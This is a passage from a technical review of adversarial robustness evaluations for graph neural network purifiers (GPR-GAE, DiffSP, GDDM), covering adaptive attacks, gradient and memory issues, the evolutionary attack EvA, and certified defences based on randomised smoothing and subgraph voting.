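The attacks on the models without the purifier used the tanh-margin loss, the usual choice. Against GPR-GAE, the plain margin loss did the most damage at every budget and with all four classifiers, so using the tanh-margin loss there too would have overstated GPR-GAE's robustness.

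They attribute the difference to how purification works but don't explain it further. One possibility is that the tanh-margin loss has almost no slope for nodes classified correctly by a wide margin. A purifier removes much of the effect of any single edge change, so many nodes may keep a wide margin early in the search, leaving the attacker with little gradient to use. The plain margin loss has the same slope at every margin.

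The attack's step size may also matter. If each purification step shrinks differences between graphs, it shrinks the gradients too. Lee and Park kept the attack's learning rate fixed while they varied the loss and the block size, so a loss with larger gradients would also have moved the search faster. In that case, a higher learning rate might strengthen the attack again. Nobody has tested either explanation.

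An attacker could start with the plain margin and switch to the tanh-margin once many nodes are close to the boundary, to avoid wasting effort on nodes the model already misclassifies.

### Signs of an incomplete search

The LRBCD results provide a check on PRBCD, which can produce every graph that LRBCD can. A perfect PRBCD search would therefore always do at least as much damage. But PRBCD did less damage than LRBCD against an undefended GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With a 25% budget on Cora, the GAT's accuracy was 36.2% under PRBCD and 29.5% under LRBCD, so the PRBCD result overstated its robustness by at least 6.7 points.

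The block size may be the reason. Against models without the purifier, Lee and Park used blocks of 250,000 candidates for LRBCD on Cora but only 10,000 for PRBCD. They chose these settings on GPRGNN, and the best settings for one classifier may not suit another.

With GPR-GAE, PRBCD did at least as much damage as LRBCD in every case but one, where LRBCD did half a point more. This is reassuring, but the comparison reveals a weak PRBCD attack only when LRBCD does better, and both used blocks of 10,000 against the purifier. Even with blocks of 50,000, 400 rounds on PubMed cover at most about a tenth of the possible node pairs.

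An attack would have to be much stronger to erase GPR-GAE's 32-point lead over the GCN. This has happened to SVD-GCN, but its good results came from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. GPR-GAE kept its lead under an attack through its gradients, which is considerably better evidence.

### The comparison with earlier purifiers

Lee and Park didn't use adaptive attacks when they compared GPR-GAE with Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT. They attacked an undefended GCN with PRBCD and gave the resulting graphs to all the purifiers. These are the accuracies with a 50% budget:

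| Model | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked | arXiv, clean | arXiv, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 71.5% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 33.1% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8% | 40.6% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% | out of memory | out of memory |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% | out of memory | out of memory |
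| GCN with GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 69.1% | 42.3% |

GPR-GAE did best on all three graphs. It lost only 4.8 points on Citeseer, whereas it had lost 18.1 points on Cora under the adaptive attack with the same relative budget. Because the graphs differ, the gap doesn't isolate how much knowing the defence helps an attacker, but it fits the pattern in earlier sections.

In the table, SVD-GCN is also 37 points ahead of the GCN on PubMed, although the same defence collapsed under an adaptive attack on Cora ML. The ranking could therefore change a great deal if each purifier were tested against an attack designed for it.

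Lee and Park left the three older purifiers out of their adaptive attacks because the purifiers use discrete, non-differentiable steps, which prevent direct gradient attacks, and because each would need a different attack strategy. The second point is true, but adaptive attacks on all three already existed. Mujkanovic and colleagues had attacked Jaccard-GCN without needing a differentiable substitute, and had published a substitute for SVD-GCN, whose decomposition isn't discrete. Li and colleagues had attacked their own defence, GOOD-AT. Reusing these attacks would have taken some work, especially on larger graphs, but non-differentiability was not a good reason to leave them out. As a result, we know that GPR-GAE beats adversarial training under adaptive attack, but not how far it beats the earlier purifiers.

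### When an attack needs too much memory

Lee and Park could not run their adaptive attack on the arXiv graph because computing the gradient required storing the purifier's internal description of every edge, including all the candidates in the current block. They write that this "could be seen as an advantage on our part".

Ordinary PGD, which considers every pair of nodes, needed too much memory to be practical even on Citeseer. Citeseer has about 2.2 million pairs, and GPR-GAE describes each pair with 512 numbers in each direction. At four bytes per number, this takes roughly 9 GB for one purification step and 46 GB for five, before counting the other intermediate results. Lee and Park used a graphics card with 80 GB.

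High memory use doesn't make the model more accurate on any attacked graph, though it may deter some attackers. The worst-case accuracy $R(\Delta)$ depends on which graphs the budget allows, not on how hard they are to find. An attacker might find a damaging graph by luck, or by transferring an attack from another model.

A defender could reasonably assume that attackers have limited computing power. The test should then state the limit, as it does for the number of edge changes, and show that no attack within the limit succeeds. One implementation running out of memory doesn't show this.

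The obstacle also looks avoidable. Lee and Park purify the arXiv graph in batches but say that a gradient attack can't work that way. The score of an edge depends only on the descriptions of the two papers it connects, so an attacker could store those descriptions, discard the much larger edge data, and recompute it one batch at a time to get the gradient. This technique, called checkpointing, is common in training large networks. Storing the descriptions of all the papers in the arXiv graph would take only about 0.7 GB per purification step. The attack would be slower but would use the same gradient.

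An attacker can use less computation by searching with one purification step instead of five, then measuring the result on the full defence. The shortened purifier would be a substitute, like the one for SVD-GCN.

The missing test matters because GPR-GAE did worst on the arXiv graph. Even the transferred attack reduced its accuracy there from 69.1% to 42.3%, only nine points above the undefended GCN.

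### What the convergence theorem proves

Lee and Park also prove that repeated purification settles down. They assume that one purification step $f$ always brings two graphs near the clean one closer together:

$$\|f(A_1) - f(A_2)\| \le L\,\|A_1 - A_2\|, \qquad L < 1.$$

If this holds, each step changes the graph by at most $L$ times as much as the step before, so the changes shrink towards zero and the process approaches a fixed graph $A^*$, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. The purifier therefore cannot keep alternating between two answers.

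The theorem doesn't guarantee that $A^*$ is the clean graph or that the classifier does well on it. For example, a purifier that deleted every edge would satisfy the assumption with $L = 0$ and reach its fixed graph in one step.

The assumption is stronger than it looks, because if it held for the clean graph and every attacked version, they would all end up at the same $A^*$, and no attack within the budget could have any effect after enough steps.

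To support the assumption, Lee and Park estimated $L$ from 100 pairs of graphs with random added edges. The largest value on Cora was 0.40. With $L = 0.40$, five steps would shrink the difference between two graphs to 1% of its original size. For an attack that changes 264 edges, the total remaining difference would be equivalent to changing one edge's weight by 0.17. Yet the adaptive attack made the model misclassify about 49 more test papers. Such a small difference is very unlikely to cause that, so for the graphs that PRBCD found, either $L$ must be much closer to 1 or the assumption must fail.

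The estimate has the same weakness as testing a defence with random edges. The largest value in a random sample can only underestimate the true maximum, and an attacker looks for the graphs that a random sample is likely to miss.

The theorem does not guarantee accuracy, because it does not bound how far a permitted attack can move the purified graph or prove that the classifier's margins are large enough to absorb that movement.

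### Tests by other researchers

The team behind ProGAP ran GPR-GAE in 2026 as one of the baselines in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*. They used poisoning attacks that took no account of it, with these results:

| Graph | Clean | Metattack, 50% of edges | GraD, 50% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.1% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| Citeseer | 65.2% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| Cora ML | 74.8% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
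| PubMed | 84.9% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

On Cora and Citeseer, the attacks had almost no effect, but clean accuracy was low. Lee and Park had reported 79.4% on clean Cora with a GCN. Low accuracy that barely changes under attack suggests that the classifier made little use of the edges, perhaps because the purifier gave most of them very low weights. Unsuitable settings could cause this.

GPR-GAE was also built for a different problem than poisoning. Its training treats the graph it receives as the clean original, so on a poisoned graph it would learn to restore the attacker's edges along with the genuine ones. The stable results don't show whether it overcame this or relied on the papers' features.

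The ProGAP team left GPR-GAE out of the test they call adaptive, so the only published adaptive attack on GPR-GAE appears to be the one Lee and Park designed themselves.

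## Regenerating the graph with a diffusion model: DiffSP and GDDM

GPR-GAE reweights the edges a graph already has. A diffusion purifier instead makes random changes to the attacked graph and then uses a trained network to rebuild it. The random changes are meant to drown out the attacker's, so that the network restores only what clean graphs normally contain. The idea comes from image classification, where a purifier called DiffPure made it popular in 2022. Researchers have since spent several years attacking the image versions, but hardly anyone has attacked the graph versions.

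### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover clean data from any stage of a process that adds noise in small steps. To purify an input, the defender adds a limited amount of noise and lets the network remove it step by step. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much also erases the original data.

Noise in an image is a small random change to every pixel. An edge can only be present or absent, so a graph purifier redraws edges at random instead. In DiffSP, the first of the two purifiers in this section, a pair of nodes keeps its state with probability $\bar\alpha_t$ after $t$ steps and otherwise gets a new one:

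$$\Pr\big(A^{(t)}_{ij} = 1\big) = \bar\alpha_t\, A'_{ij} + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\, m.$$

Here $m$ is the share of all node pairs that have an edge. In Cora, 5,278 of about 3.7 million pairs do, so $m$ is about 0.0014. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.6$, each edge has a 40% chance of disappearing, whether it is false or genuine. The noise therefore deletes about 2,100 edges and adds about 2,100 random ones elsewhere.

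### DiffSP: more noise where an attack seems likely

In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) present DiffSP, which, like GOOD-AT, is designed to avoid hand-picked properties. They made two additions to protect the useful parts of the graph.

The first varies the noise by node. DiffSP gives each node $i$ a score

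$$\Gamma_i = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1},$$

where $r_j$ is the distance to its $j$-th nearest node, measured in the classifier's last hidden layer. If the three nearest nodes are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the score is 1.4. If they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 19. A node with a close companion scores low, and one that is about equally far from everything scores high, which Luo and colleagues treat as a sign of attack. The score of an edge is the product of the scores of its two ends. DiffSP starts rebuilding high-scoring edges early and leaves the others alone until the last steps.

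The second addition limits the randomness of the rebuilding, which could otherwise produce a plausible graph too different from the original. At every step, DiffSP nudges the new graph towards the attacked one, using the gradient of an entropy-based measure of how much they have in common. Luo and colleagues found that nudging too strongly brings back the attacker's changes.

DiffSP needs only six steps on each of the node-classification graphs. Its accuracy under attack was as follows:

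| Attack | Budget | Cora, GCN | Cora, DiffSP | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, DiffSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 10% of edges | 55.6% | 75.1% | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Nettack | 5 edges per target | 49.3% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| MinMax (retrains a model as it searches) | 10% of edges | 59.9% | 75.0% | 52.1% | 61.6% |
| DICE | 20% of edges | 69.6% | 76.0% | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| Random additions | 30% of edges | 70.4% | 77.6% | 56.2% | 66.8% |

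On Photo, a graph of Amazon products that customers buy together, DiffSP did slightly worse than the GCN under DICE (83.5%, against 84.6%) and under random additions. Luo and colleagues explain that many of the edges these attacks add are plausible and therefore mislead the purifier. An attacker who knew the defence would look for edges that are both plausible and harmful.

### GDDM: rebuilding from an empty graph

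He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model*, use noise that only deletes edges, so enough of it leaves an empty graph. Their purifier, GDDM, starts from the empty graph and adds edges at random according to the network's probabilities. They trained it with between 64 and 512 steps. After each step, GDDM discards every edge that the attacked graph doesn't have:

$$A^{(t)} \leftarrow A' \circ A^{(t)}.$$

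GDDM's output is always a subset of the attacked graph, so it acts as an edge filter. Without this discarding step, accuracy on Cora was 32.5% at every attack strength, so the network alone did not produce a usable graph.

One reason may be that the network works from node degrees and never receives the papers' keywords. This makes it easy to reuse, and He and colleagues purified PubMed with a network trained on Cora. GDDM uses keywords only at the end, when it applies the old similarity rule with an added degree condition. It deletes some of the edges between the least similar papers, but only if at least one of the two has few neighbours.

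GDDM's best results against Nettack also depend on knowing which nodes the attacker is targeting. It removes all of their edges and rebuilds only those. He and colleagues also ran it without this information. With five changes per target, the accuracies were:

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | GDDM, targets unknown | GDDM, targets known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.6% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
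| Citeseer | 43.3% | 52.5% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| PubMed | 65.8% | 83.5% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

A defender rarely knows the targets in advance. Without that knowledge, GDDM did worse than the much simpler Jaccard filter on two of the three graphs.

Both purifiers also had an advantage in training. GDDM is tested against poisoning, but its network is trained on the clean graph. A defender who still had that graph could simply train the classifier on it. The PubMed test avoids this problem because the network was trained on Cora. DiffSP's node-classification tests use the same graph for training and testing, so the purifier could succeed partly by memorising edges, the flaw that Gosch and colleagues described.

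### Which model the attackers optimised against

Luo and colleagues define the attacker's goal as making the classifier fail, using a formula that omits the purifier. They also tested DiffSP against attacks on classifiers that label whole graphs, such as molecules. They report that the surrogate for these attacks was an undefended GCN with the same architecture as the protected classifier, so the attacks were non-adaptive.

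They don't name the model that PRBCD and the other gradient attacks targeted in node classification. They also don't report computing gradients through the purifier, averaging over its random choices or replacing its sampling with something differentiable. An attack on the complete defence would have needed at least some of this, so the attackers very probably optimised against the classifier alone. DICE and random additions don't optimise against any model, and standard Nettack uses its own linear surrogate.

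The accuracies fit this reading. On Cora, PRBCD lowered DiffSP's accuracy to 75.1%, only 2.5 points below its accuracy under random additions, although the random attack had three times the budget. An attack that used the purifier's gradients properly should do much more damage than random additions unless the defence is very strong.

The GDDM paper also doesn't state which model Nettack and GraD targeted, and it reports no attack through the purifier. So neither paper shows how well its purifier resists an attacker who knows about it.

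Results on images suggest that the difference could be large. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers, where attacks computed on an undefended classifier lowered accuracy only from 93.9% to 91.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their informed attack lowered it from 90.5% to 45.8%. The difference between the datasets is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

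### Randomness and long chains of steps

An informed attacker faces two difficulties with a diffusion purifier. The first is that the same graph gives a different output each time. If $\xi$ stands for all the random choices in one run, the attacker wants a graph that does harm on average:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\ell\big(f(P(A', \xi), X),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The gradient from a single run may mostly reflect that run's random choices. Attackers usually address this by averaging the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

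Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all runs can mislead the attacker, and concentrate on the vulnerable runs instead. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, repeated this attack with corrected gradients and found no clear advantage over plain averaging. The attack succeeded against DiffPure on three more of the 256 images than averaging did, but did considerably worse than averaging against another purifier.

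The second difficulty is memory, which grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives a figure of up to 25 GB for only five steps of an image model. Many testers therefore used shortcuts:

- BPDA is the approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against image preprocessors.
- The adjoint method solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the steps, so its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
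- A surrogate process removes the same noise in fewer steps, and the attacker computes gradients through this shorter version.

Checkpointing needs no approximation and could also have solved GPR-GAE's memory problem. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that it kept memory use constant regardless of how many steps the purifier took, but roughly doubled the running time.

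### How image purifiers lost their reported robustness

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that the shortcuts could make a purifier look more robust than it was. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% when the attacker used the adjoint method and 46.8% with their surrogate process. GDMP's accuracy, for a related purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

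Li, Sun and colleagues then compared several attacks on DiffPure, including their own with exact gradients. These figures are now history, but they show how much the choice of gradient mattered:

| Attack on DiffPure | Runs averaged | Attack rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | – | – | 81.4% |
| Original test, adjoint method | – | – | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim's method, repeated | – | – | 51.1% |
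| Exact gradients | 20 | 200 | 45.8% |
| Exact gradients | 40 | 200 | 45.6% |
| Exact gradients | 20 | 400 | 46.2% |

The last two rows show that doubling the number of averaged runs or the number of rounds made almost no difference. More of the same computation would therefore probably not have helped the attacker, though a better method still could.

Using many denoising steps also added little protection. With a different sampler that adds no randomness while removing noise, DiffPure scored 41.4% with one step and 41.2% with a hundred.

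Careless measurement can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) added a loss that makes the purifier's intermediate images deviate from their normal path, and reported lowering DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, purified each attacked image 50 more times, averaged the outputs and measured an accuracy of 61.6%. They warn against stopping at the purifier's first random failure and counting the attack as a success. If a purifier gives the right answer for an image in 90% of runs, an attacker who checks once in each of 100 rounds will almost certainly see it fail at least once, even without making the image any harder to classify.

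Current results are still unfavourable to DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured its accuracy at 42.8%, using exact gradients and 50 fresh runs per image. In a NeurIPS 2025 study, Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier and purified each image ten times. Accuracy was 39.5% by majority vote, and 17.2% if one wrong answer in ten counted as a success for the attacker. The second measure suits a system that lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly.

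Their most striking result concerns MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the process. Its designers reported 92.7% accuracy. The guidance is computed from a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to differentiate through it, and standard software leaves these out by default. With them included, accuracy by majority vote was 25.8%, and only 2.7% of images were classified correctly in all 128 purifications.

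Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across many pixels and limits the visible difference instead of the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy under this attack for two standard diffusion purifiers, and higher accuracy for its own newer purifier. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another image purifier, still approximates gradients with the adjoint method where computing full gradients is infeasible.

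### What changes when the data are edges

Testers need to average for graphs too, because both DiffSP and GDDM choose edges at random. The problem with guidance also applies to DiffSP, which uses a gradient to adjust its graph. A tester who left out the second derivatives would miss part of the attacked graph's influence, as happened with MimicDiffusion.

Exact gradients are less useful for graph purifiers than for image purifiers. Once the random noise in an image purifier is fixed, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, and the gradient describes that change. But suppose a graph purifier keeps an edge if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.60. If the number is 0.35, raising the threshold to 0.61 changes nothing, so the gradient through that choice is zero. The same is true of nearly every other random number. Averaging the gradient over 20 runs, or 2,000,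 still gives zero, even though the edge's chance of being kept has risen by one percentage point. Checkpointing would give the same zero gradient.

One of the two standard ways around the problem is to use a smooth substitute, as in earlier sections. This is fairly easy for GDDM, which adds random noise to separate scores for "edge" and "no edge" and picks the option with the higher noisy score. A smooth version would instead weight both options according to their noisy scores.

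The attacker can also differentiate the probabilities instead of the choices. If $p(\xi \mid A')$ is the probability of a whole sequence of choices and $\ell(\xi)$ is the resulting loss, and the loss depends on $A'$ only through those choices, then

$$\nabla_{A'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\ell(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(\xi)\, \nabla_{A'} \log p(\xi \mid A')\big].$$

This is correct on average without any smoothing, but it is usually very noisy, so it needs many more runs. If the attacked graph also affects the loss directly, as in GDDM's discarding step, the attacker has to add the ordinary gradient for that part.

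Memory is less of an obstacle on small graphs than it was for images. DiffSP's six intermediate versions of Cora would take up less than 200 MB, and checkpointing needs the full details of only one step at a time. On larger graphs, even a single step can need too much memory, because the amount grows with the square of the number of nodes. DiffSP ran out of memory on PubMed in He and colleagues' tests.

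An attacker may not need gradients to find weaknesses in GDDM. The final similarity check never deletes an edge between two nodes with many neighbours, and GDDM counts neighbours in the attacked graph. An attacker could therefore favour well-connected papers, as in the attack on SVD-GCN, or add edges to raise a paper's neighbour count above the threshold. These edges would still have to survive the random rebuilding, but the network that controls it doesn't use the papers' content. Nobody has published such an attack.

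### What an adequate test would involve

A tester should attack the whole defence, including DiffSP's node scores and guidance or GDDM's final filter, and describe any substitutes. It helps to check the gradients before starting. Du and colleagues confirmed that their checkpointed gradients matched ordinary ones to within about one part in a million. For a graph purifier, the tester should also change some edges, run the real purifier many times, and check whether the average loss moves in the direction the gradient predicts. A greedy search that uses only averaged outputs would be a further check.

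The number of averaged runs and the number of attack rounds should then both increase until accuracy stops falling. An attack on DiffSP would take 24,000 denoising steps with the settings that sufficed for DiffPure (200 rounds of 20 runs), compared with 400,000 for DiffPure's hundred-step version. Edge sampling may require averaging over more than 20 runs. Such tests take a lot of computation but are possible. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on an image purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

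For the final measurement, the tester should fix the attacked graph, discard the random numbers used in the search, and run the original purifier many times. Repeating the purification makes the measured accuracy more stable. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, but only from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. Accuracy under a global attack on a graph should vary less, because one purified copy of Cora gives predictions for more than 2,000 test papers. Testing a local attack on a single paper requires as much repetition as testing an attack on an image.

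The score should also match how the defence will be used. If the system purifies once, the tester should report the average accuracy over fresh runs. If it takes a majority vote, the tester should repeat the whole vote. If an attacker can trigger new purifications, for example by resubmitting a loan application, the tester should count how often at least one attempt succeeds.

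## How far the strongest attack found may be from the worst case: EvA and certificates

When extra rounds of an attack stop lowering accuracy, a different search method may still find a much more damaging graph. PRBCD was long the standard strong attack on graph networks, and Lee and Park used it for their adaptive test of GPR-GAE. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search without gradients, and it lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than PRBCD on average.

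A certificate approaches the worst case from the other side, by proving a level below which accuracy can't fall.

### How fractional edges mislead an attacker

The gradients that guide PGD and PRBCD describe tiny changes in an edge's weight, and the whole edge can have the opposite effect. Suppose that adding an edge with weight $s$ gives the target paper a margin of

$$m(s) = 1 + 0.5\,s - 3\max(0,\, s - 0.3).$$

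The new neighbour shares some keywords with the target's true class, which raises the margin slightly. Once the edge's weight passes 0.3, the neighbour also activates a unit in the network that favours another class. The attacker's gradient at $s = 0$ is +0.5, so the edge appears to make the target safer and the search leaves it out. But adding the whole edge gives a margin of −0.6, and the model misclassifies the target.

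Like the greedy brute force attack, gradients can also miss pairs of edges that do harm only together.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled pairs of possible edge flips around the same node in Cora ML and easily found both problems. *SPA* gives the same reason for basing a poisoning attack on search.

### How EvA works

EvA is a genetic algorithm. It numbers all the pairs of nodes and stores each candidate attack as a list of the pairs to flip, with one entry per flip in the budget. The search then runs as follows:

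1. Create 1,024 random candidates. Every flip must touch at least one of the test nodes under attack.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the test nodes.
3. Choose parents through small random contests, which the candidates with the lowest accuracy win.
4. Make new candidates by joining part of one parent's list to part of another's.
5. Replace about 1% of the flips with random ones. Each replacement must touch a test node that the model still classifies correctly.
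6. Repeat from the second step for 500 rounds.

Joining lists lets the attacker combine partial successes. If two flips in one parent defeat one paper and two flips in the other parent defeat a second, a child that inherits all four flips defeats both papers.

Earlier genetic attacks on graphs were weak. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, a basic version left a GCN's accuracy at 76.9%. Aiming the mutations at nodes not yet misclassified reduced accuracy to 68.8%, and scoring candidates by accuracy alone reduced it to 48.3%. Both changes together reduced it to 42.0%. But accuracy worked only slightly better as a score than the tanh-margin loss, which PRBCD already used, so most of EvA's advantage over PRBCD must come from the search.

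For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and gives the search no direction, so the attacker uses the tanh-margin there too.

The lists save memory, but a large graph still has too many combinations to search. For the arXiv graph, Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the test nodes into 98 groups, gave each a share of the budget, and attacked them in turn, keeping the earlier changes. With a 10% budget, this lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 47.6%. Splitting the nodes also made PRBCD considerably stronger, though EvA was still stronger.

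EvA runs the model far more often than PRBCD. At the standard settings, it evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 512,000 in total, while PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps. Graphics processors can evaluate many candidates together, so the difference in time is much smaller. On PubMed, the two attacks did similar damage when each had less than a minute. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PRBCD barely changed.

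### The comparison with PRBCD

The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML in the inductive setting, starting from 81.1% on the clean graph. Each budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the test papers, so 10% allows roughly 150 flips for about 280 papers. The attacks in the last two columns limit the changes at each node.

| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | LRBCD | EvA with local limits |
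|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 69.8% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 57.4% | 52.9% |

At the 5% budget, EvA caused about one new error per flip, and PRBCD about half as many. At 10%, EvA did more damage than PRBCD even with local limits, so PRBCD missed more damaging graphs within its budget.

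The gap was even larger on a GAT. With a 15% budget, accuracy was 39.9% under PRBCD and 9.4% under EvA. Testing the GAT with PRBCD alone would have overstated its worst-case accuracy by at least 30 points.

The choice of attack affected the GCN's score more than adversarial training did. At a 10% budget, a GCN without adversarial training scored 58.5% under PRBCD. Training against PRBCD raised this to 64.1%, but the trained model scored only 49.1% under EvA.

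EvA is not always the stronger attack. PRBCD was better at getting a single paper misclassified with one flip, but with up to ten flips it failed on 16 papers, while EvA failed on only two. On the arXiv graph with a 1% budget, PRBCD did slightly more damage than EvA until the attackers split up the test nodes.

### What EvA does to purifiers

The victims included two purifiers, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard, according to Papernotes' *EvA*, an online summary of the paper. These are the accuracies it lists for Cora ML at a 10% budget, with the undefended GCN from the table above:

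| Model | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 70% | 41% |
| GNNGuard | 66% | 45% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 68% | 62% |

SVD-GCN appears to be more than 11 points better than no defence under PRBCD, but that lead disappears under EvA. GNNGuard's lead shrinks from about 7 points under PRBCD to 3 under EvA. Soft-Median-GDC, which isn't a purifier, keeps a large lead under EvA.

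It is unclear from the summary whether PRBCD computed its gradients through the purifiers. If it attacked a plain GCN instead, the gap comes partly from ignoring the defence and only partly from weak search. EvA accounts for the defence when it runs on the defended model, because every evaluation then includes the purifier.

This makes gradient-free search a natural choice for attacking purifiers with hard deletions, such as Jaccard-GCN and GOOD-AT. If the purifier deletes a false edge, that flip adds nothing to the damage and tends to drop out of the population. Errors add to the damage when a flip causes the purifier to delete genuine edges.

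Even so, a general search may miss an attack that would be obvious to someone who understands the defence. The tailored attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced SVD-GCN to 9% accuracy with 5% of the edges, while EvA left it at 54% with a nominal 5% budget. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that EvA picks the far end of each new edge at random, so it rarely tries the few hubs that SVD-GCN preserves. An attacker could make the mutations choose hubs more often.

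The other problem with EvA is computation time, since every evaluation has to include the purifier. At EvA's standard settings, attacking DiffSP with six denoising steps and 20 averaged runs per candidate would take about 61 million denoising steps, compared with the 24,000 estimated earlier for a gradient attack. Poisoning would take even longer, because each candidate needs a newly trained model. At one second per training run, 512,000 runs would take six days, and Pro-GNN trains far more slowly. A smaller population would reduce the computation time but probably weaken the attack.

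Neither the paper's abstract nor the summary mentions attacks on GPR-GAE, GOOD-AT or the diffusion purifiers. Their reported accuracies may be too high. This is only an inference, but it is reasonable, particularly for GPR-GAE, because PRBCD missed stronger attacks on simpler models. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) also uses evolutionary search, to choose the links and features of nodes that an attacker adds to the graph.

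### Certificates from random noise

The most common certificates for graphs come from randomised smoothing. The defender makes thousands of noisy copies of the graph, classifies each one, and takes a vote for every node:

$$g_v(A) = \arg\max_y \; \Pr\big[f_v(\phi(A), X) = y\big],$$

where $\phi(A)$ is a copy of $A$ with random edges added or removed.

The simplest case shows why this can be proved safe. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, each with probability $p_-$, and the attacker only inserts them. If the attacker inserts $r$ edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p_-^{\,r}$. What remains is then an ordinary noisy copy of the clean graph. So if the correct class had a share $p$ of the votes before the attack, its share afterwards is at least $p_-^{\,r}\, p$, and the prediction can't change as long as

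$$p_-^{\,r}\, p > \tfrac12.$$

With $p_- = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, this holds for up to six insertions. The defender must estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy graphs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

The noise is harmful because each voter in this example receives only a tenth of the citations. Noise that adds edges can be even more harmful.

### Putting a purifier inside the certificate

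The proof doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so a defender can put a purifier $P$ before $f$, and the same certificate applies to $f(P(\cdot), X)$. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with three purifiers, including a Jaccard filter that both removes and adds edges.

Lai and colleagues got their best results on Citeseer with a trained similarity model. With noise heavy enough to certify against 20 inserted edges, ordinary smoothing had a clean accuracy of 14.7%, no better than guessing among six classes. The purifier raised clean accuracy to 70.9%. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and provably still would under any attack within the budget. It rose from 14.7% to 72.6% with both the purifier and a rule that discarded low-confidence votes, which required a new proof.

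Here the purifier mainly removes noise that the defender added. The certificate covers the whole procedure of adding noise, purifying, classifying and voting, so it doesn't extend to a Jaccard filter used once in front of a GCN, which informed attackers can still defeat.

All three purifiers also assess edges using only the nodes' features. Some of the certified accuracy may therefore reflect how informative the features are, and a classifier that ignores the graph is immune to every edge attack.

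### A certificate without chance

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) replaces random noise with a fixed division of the graph. In the simpler version of its method, which is called PGNNCert, a hash function assigns every edge to one of $S$ subgraphs. The defender trains a separate classifier on each subgraph, and the classifiers vote.

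A changed edge affects only one subgraph and so at most one vote. That vote may move from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, then, ignoring a small correction for ties, the prediction is safe against any

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes. With 50 classifiers that split 38 to 8 between the two leading classes, no 15 changes can alter the answer.

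This method could also include a purifier, as long as it cleans each subgraph separately. Purifying the whole graph before dividing it could break the proof, because one false edge might cause the purifier to change edges in many subgraphs.

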